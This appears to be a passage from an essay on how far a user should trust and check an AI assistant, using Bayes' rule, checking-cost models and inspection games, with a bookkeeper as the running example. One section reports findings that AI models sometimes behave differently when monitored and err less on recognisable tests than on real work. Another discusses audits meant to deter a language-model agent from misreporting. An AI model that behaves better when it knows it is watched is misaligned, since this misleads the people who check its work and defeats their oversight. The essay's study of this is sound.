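Bayes' rule determines how far an AI's answer should move a belief. Suppose a bookkeeper's own evidence makes her 25 percent confident that a cost is tax-deductible. An AI assistant then tells her that it is, and on such questions the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Of 400 costs for which her evidence looks like this, about 100 are deductible, and the assistant calls 90 of those deductible. It also wrongly calls 30 of the other 300 deductible. Of the 120 costs it calls deductible, 90 really are, so she should now be 75 percent confident.

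The bookkeeper began at odds of 1 to 3. The assistant is nine times as likely to say yes if the cost is deductible as if it isn't, so her new odds are 9 to 3. Someone with no view would begin at 1 to 1 and end at 90 percent, where preemption would put everybody. Someone who began at 5 percent would end at 32 percent and should still think the claim is probably false. If the bookkeeper had started at 75 percent, the assistant's yes would add to her evidence and take her to 96 percent, higher than either her own estimate or the assistant's accuracy.

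### When the calculation fails

The step from 25 to 75 percent treats the bookkeeper's evidence and the assistant's answer as separate, which they often aren't. If her doubt comes from the wording of an invoice she has pasted into the chat, the assistant's answer already reflects that wording, and she counts the same evidence twice if she discounts the answer because of it. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time when it says yes to invoices worded like this one, she should be 90 percent confident that its yes is right.

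Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, give a limited defence of preemption. They argue that learning what an authority believes typically gives a layperson reason to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and has done it better than she could. She still has that evidence, but she should no longer rely on it directly. The argument is strong when the authority has in fact seen the evidence. A user can often check this with an AI assistant, because she knows which documents she gave it, though not what was in its training data.

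The accuracy figure can also mislead, because a system that is right 90 percent of the time overall can still be a poor guide when it says yes. An assistant that says yes to 98 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones scores 90 percent on a test in which five claims in six are true. But it is only about twice as likely to say yes to a true claim as to a false one, so its yes should move the bookkeeper from 25 percent to about 40 percent, not 75. She needs to know how often the assistant agrees with false claims, which a single accuracy score doesn't show.

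Asking the assistant again doesn't help much either, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes. Two independent sources, each right 90 percent of the time, would take her from 25 percent to 96 percent if both said yes. A second yes from the same assistant adds far less, as does a yes from a website that draws on the same faulty guidance.

### Uncertainty about who knows better

Bokros judges the competing policies by how accurate they make a person's probabilities. If an authority's probabilities are better founded and the user has no evidence it lacks, adopting its probability makes her exactly as accurate as it is, and mixing in her own makes her less accurate. This supports deference unless the user has new evidence. For example, an amateur detective who finds a clue the police have missed should believe what the chief inspector would believe if she knew about it, but he may not be able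 to work out what that is. Someone using a chat assistant can often avoid this problem by typing in the missing fact and asking again.

A further problem is that people are rarely certain who the better judge is. Bokros therefore proposes a weighted rule:

new probability = c × (the other's probability) + (1 − c) × (one's own probability)

Here c is one's confidence that the other is the better judge of the claim. When the assistant puts a claim at 90 percent and the bookkeeper puts it at 25, she should settle on about 87 percent if she is 95 percent confident that the assistant is the better judge, and on about 71 percent if she is 70 percent confident. Full deference is right only when c is 1, so Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is correct in most real cases. But with a recognised expert, c should be so high that one's own opinion makes almost no difference.

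The weighted rule averages two parties' figures, and it suits cases where both have judged the same evidence and it is unclear who judges it better. The Bayesian calculation multiplies odds, and it suits cases where they have separate evidence. An average always falls between the two figures, while multiplying odds can give a result outside them. A user who doesn't know whether the assistant has seen the same evidence as she has doesn't know which method to apply.

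The rule also helps with a well-known objection to deference. A doctor whose advice has always been excellent tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. If the doctor's word replaces the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds left for rejecting the advice. Bokros answers that deference is conditional. A person must either defer to someone he judges superior on a claim or give up that judgment, and here the patient should give it up. He might be 99 percent sure that the doctor knows better on any medical matter, but he is much more certain that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. This answer works because the error is obvious, so it gives no protection against a dose that is wrong by a factor of two.

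### Lange's four conditions

Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption are more serious when applied to AI. Because a system performs so well on average, users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Systems that filter what people see can also shape the beliefs people would use to judge those systems. A doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with a system's unexplained one gives up her own reasons without getting others to replace them.

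Lange instead proposes a total evidence view, in which an AI's output adds to a user's reasons without replacing them. The user defers to the system by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds: the claim falls outside the domain where the system has been validated, the system shows evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The bookkeeper would hold back if nobody had tested the assistant on the relevant country's tax law, if it kept filing train fares under entertainment, if her accountant disagreed, or if she remembered that a "client dinner" was really a birthday party.

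These are sensible grounds for doubt, but the rule is less of a compromise than the view behind it. Lange's definition makes the output one reason among others, while the procedure only lets the user defer or not defer. If none of the conditions holds, she defers, as she would under preemption. The rule doesn't specify how far her belief should move if one does hold. The Bayesian calculation fills part of this gap for the fourth condition by giving the weight of independent evidence.

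The conditions also work only if someone notices that they hold. Lange argues that having to watch for them keeps professionals engaged and so slows the loss of their skills. That may be optimistic, because the rule gives a radiologist a reason to maintain her skills but doesn't help her do so if the system is nearly always right and she seldom has to disagree with it.

Lange concluded in 2025 that few AI systems would easily qualify as authorities, since they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability and some way for users to detect trouble. Narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation came closest. Lange recommends staying sceptical of the many systems that fall short and not deferring to them. Their answers can still count as evidence. An assistant that is right 65 percent of the time on yes/no questions is no authority, but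 if its errors are independent of the bookkeeper's evidence, a "yes" from it should still raise her confidence from 25 percent to 38 percent.

### Letting the expert decide

So far the expert has mostly answered yes or no, but an AI system can also report a probability. The natural rule, which philosophers call Reflection, is to adopt whatever probability the expert reports. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this rule fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. If I suppose that a certain forecaster is the expert, I am certain under that supposition that she is. Under Reflection, I must also adopt her doubt about whether she is the expert, so I would have to be both certain and uncertain of the same thing.

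They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of one's own. The expert gets something like a power of attorney. The condition on beliefs that corresponds to this is total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is the user's own expectation. In words, if she learns that the expert's estimate is at least a certain amount, her own estimate should be at least that amount too. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to preferring the expert's probabilities for every decision. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

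Total trust does not require agreement. Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that the bookkeeper is 50 percent confident that an invoice is a duplicate. She knows that the assistant will report 90 percent if the invoice is a duplicate and 20 percent if it isn't. In both cases the assistant's figure is closer to the truth than hers, so she would rather use its figure to decide. But if she learns that it reported 90 percent, she should become certain that the invoice is a duplicate, rather than just 90 percent confident, because the assistant reports 90 percent only for duplicates.

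Few experts deserve total trust on everything. Dorst and colleagues defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Local trust covers a single question: the user would hand over any decision whose outcome depends only on the answer to that question. Another of their examples, recast for the bookkeeper, shows how this differs from adopting the expert's figure. She wants to know whether a cost is deductible, and there are four equally likely cases:

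| Case | Deductible? | Assistant's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 100% |
| B | Yes | 60% |
| C | No | 60% |
| D | No | 0% |

Before hearing from the assistant, she puts the chance that the cost is deductible at 50 percent. When the assistant reports 60 percent, the cost is deductible only half the time, so she should not adopt its figure. Yet she should prefer its figures to her own view alone. Suppose that claiming the cost gains her 45 pounds if it is deductible and loses her 55 in penalties and wasted time if it isn't. A claim is then worth making only if the chance is above 55 percent. On her own, she would never claim and would gain nothing. If she adopted the assistant's figures, she would claim in cases A, B and C and gain 8.75 pounds on average. If she corrected its figures using what she knows of its record, she would claim only in case A and gain 11.25 pounds on average.

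Her trust is local because there are other decisions she would make herself. One is an offer with the same gain and loss that takes effect only when the assistant reports 60 percent. The assistant would accept it based on its own figure, and she would lose 2.50 pounds on average. The outcome of that offer depends on how the assistant's figures relate to the truth, and she has better information about that than the assistant does.

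Handing over a decision in this sense means combining the expert's probabilities with the user's own gains and losses. An AI agent that files the claim itself may weigh a penalty differently than the user would, so trusting its probabilities is not enough to justify letting it act.

### Coherent and incoherent limits

The bookkeeper's 600-pound budget, halfway between her estimate and the assistant's, is the right estimate if they have the same information about the repair and she thinks each is equally likely to be the better judge of it. If she knows that the assistant has priced hundreds of similar repairs accurately while she has priced two, she has no good reason to split the difference, and doing so will make her budgets worse.

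A blanket discount fails the same test. Some users might decide never to be more than 70 percent confident in anything an AI tells them. A bookkeeper who followed this rule would be underconfident if her own checks had found the assistant right on 95 percent of expense items and she had no contrary evidence about the current one. The rule would also allow her to be 70 percent confident on questions the assistant gets right half the time, which is too much.

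She also shouldn't fully believe the batches she hasn't opened. Suppose she leaves 800 items unchecked and estimates a 5 percent error rate from checking the others. She should expect about 40 mistakes among the 800. She can still act fully on every item by entering it in the ledger, since each is very probably right, even though she is sure that some are wrong. This is coherent as long as she is about 95 percent confident in each item, not certain.

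To set these weights, she needs to know three things: how often the assistant affirms true and false claims of the kind in question, whether it has already used her evidence, and on which cases her own judgment is better. She can often answer the second from what she has typed into the chat. For the other two she needs a record of checked answers, and her choice of which answers to check will affect the result. In the example with 100 questions, a user who checked only the answers she disagreed with would find the AI wrong on 7 of 34, or 21 percent. That is twice its real error rate, so she would give its word too little weight.

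## How much checking pays

A user needs a record of checked answers to know how far to believe an AI assistant, but every check takes time. The simplest way to decide how much to check is to compare the time a check takes with the loss it prevents on average.

### The basic rule

A check prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the user notices. She should therefore check an output if

error rate × detection rate × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

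Suppose a wrong expense category takes the bookkeeper 60 minutes to fix at the end of the year if she misses it earlier. Checking an item takes her 2 minutes, and she catches 80 percent of errors. If the assistant gets 5 percent of items wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If the assistant gets 2 percent wrong, a check saves only 0.96 minutes on average, and she should skip it. The break-even error rate is 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2 percent.

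If all the items are alike, every check is worth the same, so she should check either all of them or none. Over 1,000 items at a 5 percent error rate, checking everything saves her 400 minutes and checking half saves 200. At a 2 percent error rate, checking everything wastes 1,040 minutes and checking half wastes 520. By this reasoning, her habit of opening one batch of expenses in five is a mistake at almost any error rate.

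Factory engineers call the same result the all-or-none rule, which W. Edwards Deming described in *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's quality-control guide *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the quantities involved: the share of incoming parts that are defective, the cost of inspecting one part, and the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product and that a defective part always makes the product fail. The bookkeeper has no such final test. Some of her errors may surface only in a tax inspection, or never, so she has to guess the loss they cause.

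### Short checks and long ones

The basic rule treats a check as a fixed act, but the bookkeeper can glance at an item or spend ten minutes with the receipts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, lets the length of a check vary. A worker receives a draft and looks for an error. If there is one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

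where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes of looking therefore achieve the most. In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, a caught error takes 10 minutes to repair, and an uncaught one costs 600 minutes later. Checking pays only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent.

Above that rate, the worker should check every draft for κ × ln(error rate / 0.85%) minutes, which is 4.3 minutes at a 2 percent error rate and 12.3 minutes at 10 percent. In both cases she stops when the chance of a missed error has fallen to 0.85 percent, because further checking is then no longer worth the time. A better AI system therefore shortens her checking, but the number of errors that reach the client starts to fall only once the system is so good that she doesn't check at all.

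In this model, the middle ground is in how thoroughly she checks each draft, and she still checks either all of the drafts or none. The missed errors stay exactly constant under the model's detection formula, but Lijo found that they don't with differently shaped detection curves.

The model also estimates how much time misplaced trust wastes. Suppose the true error rate is above 8.5 percent and the worker thinks it is a tenth of that. She spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra errors take up more time later than she saved, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If she instead thinks the error rate is ten times what it is, she loses only 7 minutes. A user who is unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards checking more.

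Lijo tested some of these predictions on a Claude model that reviewed drafts of short financial briefs. Each draft contained nine figures, and some drafts had a planted error. The model could look up the true figures one at a time. Its instructions told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model looked up either everything or nothing in 96 percent of cases. It checked nothing in three quarters of cases when the error rate was 2 percent, and always checked everything when the rate was 10 percent or higher.

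Yet a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, because the reviewer was good at guessing which line was wrong. At a 5 percent error rate, the average time lost to checking and missed errors would have been 3 + 0.05 × 0.68 × 600 = 23.4 minutes with a single lookup, compared with 27 minutes with a full check and 30 with no check. A partial check was therefore the best policy, but the reviewer hardly ever chose it.

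In another part of the experiment, 30 percent of the drafts were wrong, but the instructions gave the error rate as 3 percent. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5 percent of the briefs still contained wrong figures. When the reviewer had the true rate, no wrong figures remained. These results come from one AI model following explicit prices, so they are not evidence about how people check.

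### Unequal stakes

The bookkeeper's tasks differ far more than two expense items do. If the assistant prepares a payment to the wrong account, fixing it might take 600 minutes. At a 2 percent error rate, checking such a payment saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 = 9.6 minutes on average, well above the 2 minutes the check takes. She might spend 20 minutes apologizing for a clumsy sentence in a letter, so checking for one saves only 0.32 minutes. She should check every payment and no letters. Her trust in the assistant is then partial overall, although within each kind of task she checks either everything or nothing.

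The share of tasks worth checking shrinks as the assistant improves. Suppose that of her 1,000 tasks each month, 500 carry a possible loss of 20 minutes, 300 a loss of 60, 150 a loss of 200 and 50 a loss of 600. If the assistant is equally reliable on all of them, the rule gives these results:

| Error rate | Tasks worth checking | Share checked | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to uncaught errors |
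|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | All | 100% | 2,000 | 2,640 |
| 5% | Loss of 60 or more | 50% | 1,000 | 1,280 |
| 2% | Loss of 200 or more | 20% | 400 | 800 |
| 1% | Loss of 600 | 5% | 100 | 640 |
| 0.3% | None | 0% | 0 | 264 |

Once the error rate falls below about 0.4 percent, even the payments are not worth checking. Better performance justifies each reduction in checking, so none of the decline is drift. When the error rate halves from 2 percent to 1 percent, however, her losses from uncaught errors fall by only a fifth, because she has stopped checking the 200-minute tasks.

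If stakes alone justified partial trust, it would be temporary for any system that kept improving. But people tend to give a better assistant riskier work. If the bookkeeper let the assistant file a return where an error could waste 6,000 minutes, a 2-minute check with the same detection rate would save time on average until the error rate fell to about 0.04 percent.

Unequal error rates make partial checking worthwhile in the same way. Suppose the assistant gets 11 percent of foreign-currency expenses wrong and 1 percent of the rest, and one expense in ten is in a foreign currency. The overall error rate is 2 percent, so she would check nothing if she could not tell the two kinds apart. Because she can, she should check only the foreign-currency expenses. She then checks a tenth of the expenses and catches 44 percent of the errors.

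Tasks where errors do the most harm are often slow to check as well. Confirming how a country taxes a certain kind of grant might take 40 minutes of reading. At a 2 percent error rate, that check would save only 9.6 minutes on average, even if an error would lose the bookkeeper 600 minutes. She may therefore be leaving her most dangerous outputs unchecked for good reasons.

### What a check reveals

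To apply the rule, the bookkeeper needs to know the assistant's error rate, which she can learn only by checking. A check can therefore catch an error in one item and also help her decide what to do with the rest.

Suppose the assistant's maker releases a new version. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance it gets 2 percent of expenses wrong and a 20 percent chance it gets 10 percent wrong. Her expected error rate is 3.6 percent, which is below the break-even rate of 4.2 percent, so by the basic rule she should check nothing. But if the true rate is 10 percent, each check would save her an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 − 2 = 2.8 minutes, or 2,800 minutes over the next 1,000 items.

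She does better if she checks 50 random items first. On average, these checks take only about 14 minutes more than they save. She should find about four errors if the true rate is 10 percent and about one if it is 2 percent. If she checks the other 950 items only when she finds at least three errors, she will make the right choice 77 percent of the time if the assistant is bad and 95 percent of the time if it is good. This plan saves about 360 minutes on average compared with checking nothing, and about 630 compared with checking everything.

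This gives the bookkeeper a reason to check some of a set of identical items and leave the others, but only while she is uncertain about the error rate. If the rate never changed, she could take one large sample, learn the rate and stop sampling. But companies keep replacing their models and her own work changes, so she has to keep sampling to find out whether the rate is still the same.

Stopping checks altogether takes more evidence than most users have. Lijo calculates that a worker with a break-even error rate of 0.85 percent needs to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that the system's error rate is below that. The number of drafts needed is about three divided by the break-even rate. "Autonomy is earned by checking", Lijo writes, and adds that a leaderboard score cannot replace it. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, the model that wrote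 the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Its error rate was therefore below 2.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The break-even rate was 4.5 percent, so the review could have stopped at those stakes.

The 95 percent standard is stricter than minimising expected cost requires. Someone who starts out treating every error rate as equally likely should expect an error rate of 1 / (n + 2) after n clean checks, which is below 0.85 percent after 117 clean drafts. But the bookkeeper misses a fifth of errors when she checks payments, so she would need about 900 clean checks by Lijo's standard and about 300 by the laxer one. At 50 payments a month, that would take eighteen months or six months, and the assistant will probably have changed by then. She will rarely have good grounds to stop checking the tasks where an error costs the most.

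### When someone else bears the loss

So far the person who checks has counted the whole loss. Suppose instead that 40 of the 60 minutes lost to a wrong expense category fall on a colleague in another department. At a 5 percent error rate, a check now saves the bookkeeper 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes of her own time. If she cares only about her own time, she will check nothing, even though checking everything would save the office time overall.

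*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this conflict into a model of a worker and an institution. The worker chooses how likely she is to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. Extra effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. Huang and colleagues prove that her best choice is always one of three options: do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. Small differences between workers can shift them abruptly from one option to another.

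In the paper's main example, the AI system succeeds at 65 percent of tasks and the worker at 75 percent. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so she loses 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 units on average when she hands over a task unchecked. A worker who is poor at spotting the system's errors delegates everything and checks nothing if doing the task herself would take 1.5 units of effort, but does everything by hand if it would take 1.3. The institution values success at 26 units and bears only 30 percent of the burden of effort, so it loses about 2.2 units on each task delegated by the worker who would have spent 1.5.

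Workers choose intermediate levels of delegation if delegating more becomes steadily harder, for instance because it disrupts their routine. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, the first worker hands over half her tasks. But only workers with effort costs between 1.4 and 1.6 units choose a middle level, and the others remain at an extreme. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also smooths the jumps, since the same worker may choose differently at each level of difficulty.

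Lijo disagrees with Huang and colleagues about why people check too little, because they start from different assumptions. Lijo assumes a worker who minimises the total time everyone loses, so she checks too little only if she overestimates the system. Telling her the measured error rate corrects this. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who knows the exact error rate may still check too little, because the losses fall mostly on someone else. She needs an incentive, such as a reward for checking. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI system can make matters worse, because it can lead workers who are good at the task but poor at checking to stop doing the task by hand.

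### When checking gets more expensive

Both models take a person's skill at checking as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens to that skill across a whole economy as AI systems take over more work. Their cost of checking a task is

wage × time until the outcome is known / experience of the checker

A firm can afford to check a task only if checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. The time needed to check varies widely. A programmer learns within moments whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth funding. Automating a task costs less as computing power grows, so machines can do more tasks cheaply, but human time and experience limit how many of those tasks people can check.

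Experience may even decline. In the model, people gain it by doing the work or by practising in simulations, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. As machines take over routine work, juniors get less practice and checking takes longer. Under the basic rule, if a bookkeeper who no longer sorts expenses herself needs 4 minutes for a check that used to take 2, her break-even error rate doubles from 4.2 to 8.3 percent. With an assistant that gets 5 percent wrong, she would be right to switch from checking everything to checking nothing, even though the assistant has not improved.

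Catalini and colleagues call the present arrangement, in which people oversee AI systems, dynamically unstable. In their equations, though, the equilibrium is stable in the ordinary sense, because experience returns to a steady level after a disturbance for any fixed amount of work and practice. That level sinks because automation keeps removing the practice that sustains it. People could prevent this by practising more, for example in simulations.

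The pessimism also depends on humans continuing to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to check AI, which would be far cheaper, but they assume that the checker shares many of the blind spots of the system it checks. Their model does not establish how many it shares, which is an empirical question. Their fraction also ties the cost of a check to how long the outcome takes to emerge, but some checks can be done sooner. For example, a bookkeeper can compare an expense with its receipt today, even if the tax authority will not look at it for three years.

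### Auditing someone who reacts

In all these calculations, the assistant's error rate stays the same however often the bookkeeper checks. People, however, may take more care when they think an inspection is likely. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to the arms-control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

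Suppose the bookkeeper hires a clerk to enter expenses. He can read each receipt or guess, and a guess is always wrong. Guessing saves him effort worth 30 pence, but he loses 90 pence if she catches him. As before, a check takes her 2 minutes and has an 80 percent chance of catching an error that would otherwise take up 60 minutes of her time.

If she always checked, the clerk would never guess. Her checks would find nothing and she would want to stop. If she never checked, he would always guess and she would want to start again. The only equilibrium is for both to act at random. She has to check often enough that guessing gains him nothing on average, which means

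0.8 × share checked × (30 + 90) = 30

or about 31 percent of items. He guesses on 4.2 percent of them, the break-even error rate of the basic rule. At that rate she loses nothing by checking and gains nothing, so she is content to check at random.

She can do better by announcing a rate slightly above 31 percent and keeping to it. The clerk then has no reason to guess, and her average loss per item drops from 2.5 minutes to a little over 0.6. Avenhaus and colleagues call this kind of public commitment by an inspector "leadership". The difficulty is that she has to keep checking even after the clerk becomes honest and the checks find nothing.

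Economists study a related problem called costly state verification. A borrower knows how much his business has earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit, so the borrower is tempted to understate his earnings. A simple contract sets a fixed repayment and has the lender audit whenever the borrower says he cannot pay. If the lender can commit to auditing a random share of these claims and punishing lies heavily enough, she can keep the borrower honest with fewer audits. As in the clerk's case, random checks work because the person being checked responds to the chance of being caught.

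An ordinary AI assistant doesn't respond in this way. If the bookkeeper checks a third of the assistant's work instead of a tenth, the model behind it stays the same, and she has no fine to impose on it. So the 31 percent figure doesn't apply to her assistant, and neither does any other audit rate meant to deter. She may still have reason to check a random sample, but its size depends on what she needs to learn.

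The companies that sell AI services do respond to users' checks. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models firms that buy answers from large AI models, choose how much to verify them, and resell them. Customers cannot see this effort, but they leave for good after a false answer. A firm verifies nothing if future business is worth nothing to it, but if future business matters enough, the threat of losing it sustains real effort. Firms also verify more in markets where more of the customers have a lot to lose. A user's checks can therefore improve a service even if they don't change the underlying model, provided she notices the errors and can switch to another firm.

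AI agents that pursue a payoff are a less certain case. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, give a condition for audits to deter an agent from misreporting. If honest and dishonest reports cost the same to produce, it reduces to

chance of detection ≥ gain from misreporting / (gain + penalty)

With the clerk's figures this gives 25 percent, which is the result of checking 31 percent of items and catching 80 percent of the false ones among them. They then had one language model propose trades and another approve or reject them under random audits. Unsafe approvals stayed rare across the audit rates and incentives they tried. This is encouraging for the arrangement as a whole, which also required proposals to include specific claims that the other agent could check. But because the result varied so little with the audit rate, it is weak evidence that the threat of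 an audit kept the proposing agent honest.

Audits can also change a model's later behavior through training, if a developer audits a random share of its outputs and lowers its reward for the errors. This happens before the bookkeeper uses the assistant, so her own audit rate still has no effect on how it behaves.

### When a system can tell that it is being checked

A sample shows the error rate only if the system behaves the same on checked and unchecked work. Suppose an assistant makes errors on 1 percent of the items it can recognise as tests and on 6 percent of the others. A bookkeeper who relied on the tests would stop checking, because 1 percent is well below her break-even rate of 4.2 percent. Each check she skipped would lose her an average of 0.06 × 0.8 × 60 − 2 = 0.88 minutes. More tests of the same kind would make her more confident in the 1 percent figure, even though it is wrong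 for the unchecked work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before their release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report on the same research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

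Staged tests may contain clues that ordinary work lacks. A bookkeeper can largely avoid this problem by checking real work and choosing the items only after the assistant has finished them, so that it can't predict which receipts she will open. Planted invoices give less protection, since they may look made up. Checking finished work is harder with an AI agent that pays suppliers as it goes, because the money has left the account by the time she chooses her sample. She would have to hold each day's payments until she had chosen which ones to check.

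## Models in which trust and checking feed back on each other

The bookkeeper uses her estimate of the error rate to decide how much to check, and that estimate comes from her own checks. If she checks less, she has less evidence about how much she should check.

### Two loops

Either of the feedback loops that make an equilibrium unstable could push her out of partial trust. In the no-checking loop, she checks less, finds fewer errors, and so checks even less. In the no-use loop, she uses the system less and sees fewer of its good answers, so her trust stays low.

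The no-checking loop depends partly on how she keeps count. Suppose the assistant gets 5 percent of 1,000 monthly items wrong and she catches 80 percent of the errors in the items she checks. She finds 40 errors if she checks everything, 8 if she checks 200 items and 2 if she checks 50. Dividing by the number of items checked gives 4 percent each time, but if she remembers only how many errors she found that month, the assistant seems to have become twenty times better when she goes from checking everything to checking 50 items.

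Suppose she goes by that impression and, for every 1 percent of a month's items in which she notices an error, checks 20 percent of the items the next month. She starts by checking everything and notices errors in 4 percent of items, so she then checks 80 percent. She now notices errors in 3.2 percent of all items, so she checks 64 percent the month after. After a year she checks only 7 percent. If she were more cautious and checked 30 percent of items for every 1 percent, her checking would grow until she checked everything. In either case, no level between checking nothing and checking everything would last.

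Either of two small changes makes a middle level of checking stable. If she divides the errors she finds by the number of items she checked, she arrives at a 4 percent error rate each month and keeps checking 80 percent of items. If she still goes by her impression but always checks an additional random 5 percent of items, her checking settles at 25 percent (5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25) and returns there after a disturbance.

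The loop also requires that trust reduces checking. This is plausible, but *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) finds that none of the research it discusses directly tests it in everyday chatbot use. Much of that research concerns decision aids whose advice people could not verify at the time, whereas chatbot users can quickly look up a fact.

### Learning only from what one samples

The no-use loop is a case of the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Someone who underrates an assistant stops using it and so doesn't discover the mistake, whereas someone who overrates it discovers theirs through continued use. Adapting more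 slowly reduces this bias, but people then stay longer with options that really are bad.

The bias can appear even when people don't give up an option entirely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected value of her final average is −0.14, and 59 percent of such learners end with a negative average. This happens because ten more draws dilute a lucky start much more than one more draw dilutes an unlucky start.

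Denrell also proves that, in the reverse case, people who sample less after good early results end up with too favourable a view. This applies to a bookkeeper who relaxes after a clean start, even if she correctly divides the errors she found by the items she checked. Suppose the error rate is 5 percent and she catches every error she looks at. She checks 20 items, then 10 more if she has found no errors or 100 more if she has found any. She has a 36 percent chance of finding no errors in the first 20. When that happens, her final estimate averages 1.7 percent. Over all starts, her estimate averages 4.1 percent. The bias shrinks as she checks more items, so it does the most harm if she stops early.

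Mathematicians study the extreme case, in which people stop sampling altogether, as a bandit problem. A player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the one she plays. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) describes a player with one option that always pays the same and another whose payoff she doesn't know. If she chooses only by her current beliefs, she will never return to the unknown option once she has left it, because she learns nothing more about it. Settling permanently on the worse option in this way is called incomplete learning.

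A user can be quite likely to abandon a more accurate assistant for good. Suppose she answers 75 percent of questions correctly by herself, while the assistant would get 90 percent right. She begins as if she had already seen it get four out of five right, and she uses it as long as her running estimate of its accuracy is at least 75 percent. If its first answer is wrong, her estimate falls to four out of six, or about 67 percent, and she stops using it. About 26 percent of such users would give up on the assistant permanently, most of them because of an error in its first two answers.

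Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that such failures occur for a wide range of people who choose whatever currently looks best. In their model, people choose one after another and see all earlier results. A small share of optimists, who judge each option by the upper end of what the evidence allows, largely prevents these failures. In an office where people share their results, one colleague who keeps trying the assistant could do the same for those who have given up on it.

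Giving up too early can even be rational. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of this research, credits Rothschild (1974) with showing that an optimal learner may settle on the worse option if she values future rewards less than present ones. A user who needs an assistant for only a month has little reason to give it a second chance.

### Switching at a threshold

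Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built the no-use loop into a model of an operator who can run a plant automatically or by hand. It extends a psychological theory in which a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to trigger a decision. At each step n:

1. The operator updates her belief B about how capable the automation is. If she can observe its true capability C, her belief moves part of the way there: B(n) = B(n−1) + (C(n−1) − B(n−1)) / b₁. The clearer the display, the smaller b₁. If she can't observe it, her belief drifts back towards her initial opinion.
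2. Trust follows belief with a delay: T(n) = (1−s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + noise.
3. Her self-confidence follows her belief about her own manual skill in the same way.
4. Her preference for automatic control is her trust minus her self-confidence.
5. She switches to manual control when this preference falls below −θ, and back to automatic only when it rises above θ.

The delay and the threshold produce inertia. Suppose the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.7 and a fault cuts the automation's capability from 1 to 0.2. With Gao and Lee's values for a fairly clear display (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27) and no noise, her trust falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.35. She takes over at the fourth step, although manual control was better as soon as the fault occurred. After a repair, she needs seven more steps to return to automatic control, provided she can watch the automation while it is off.

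If she can't see how the system performs while she isn't using it, she will return to it only if her initial good opinion comes back. At the rate Gao and Lee use, that would take about 160 steps, and if her initial opinion had been much lower, she would never use it again. They suggest that whether people can see the performance of a system they aren't using may explain why trust recovered quickly after faults in some experiments and incompletely in others. Both cases can occur with AI assistants. A bookkeeper who has stopped using an assistant for expenses learns nothing about it unless it keeps suggesting categories that she sees but doesn't use.

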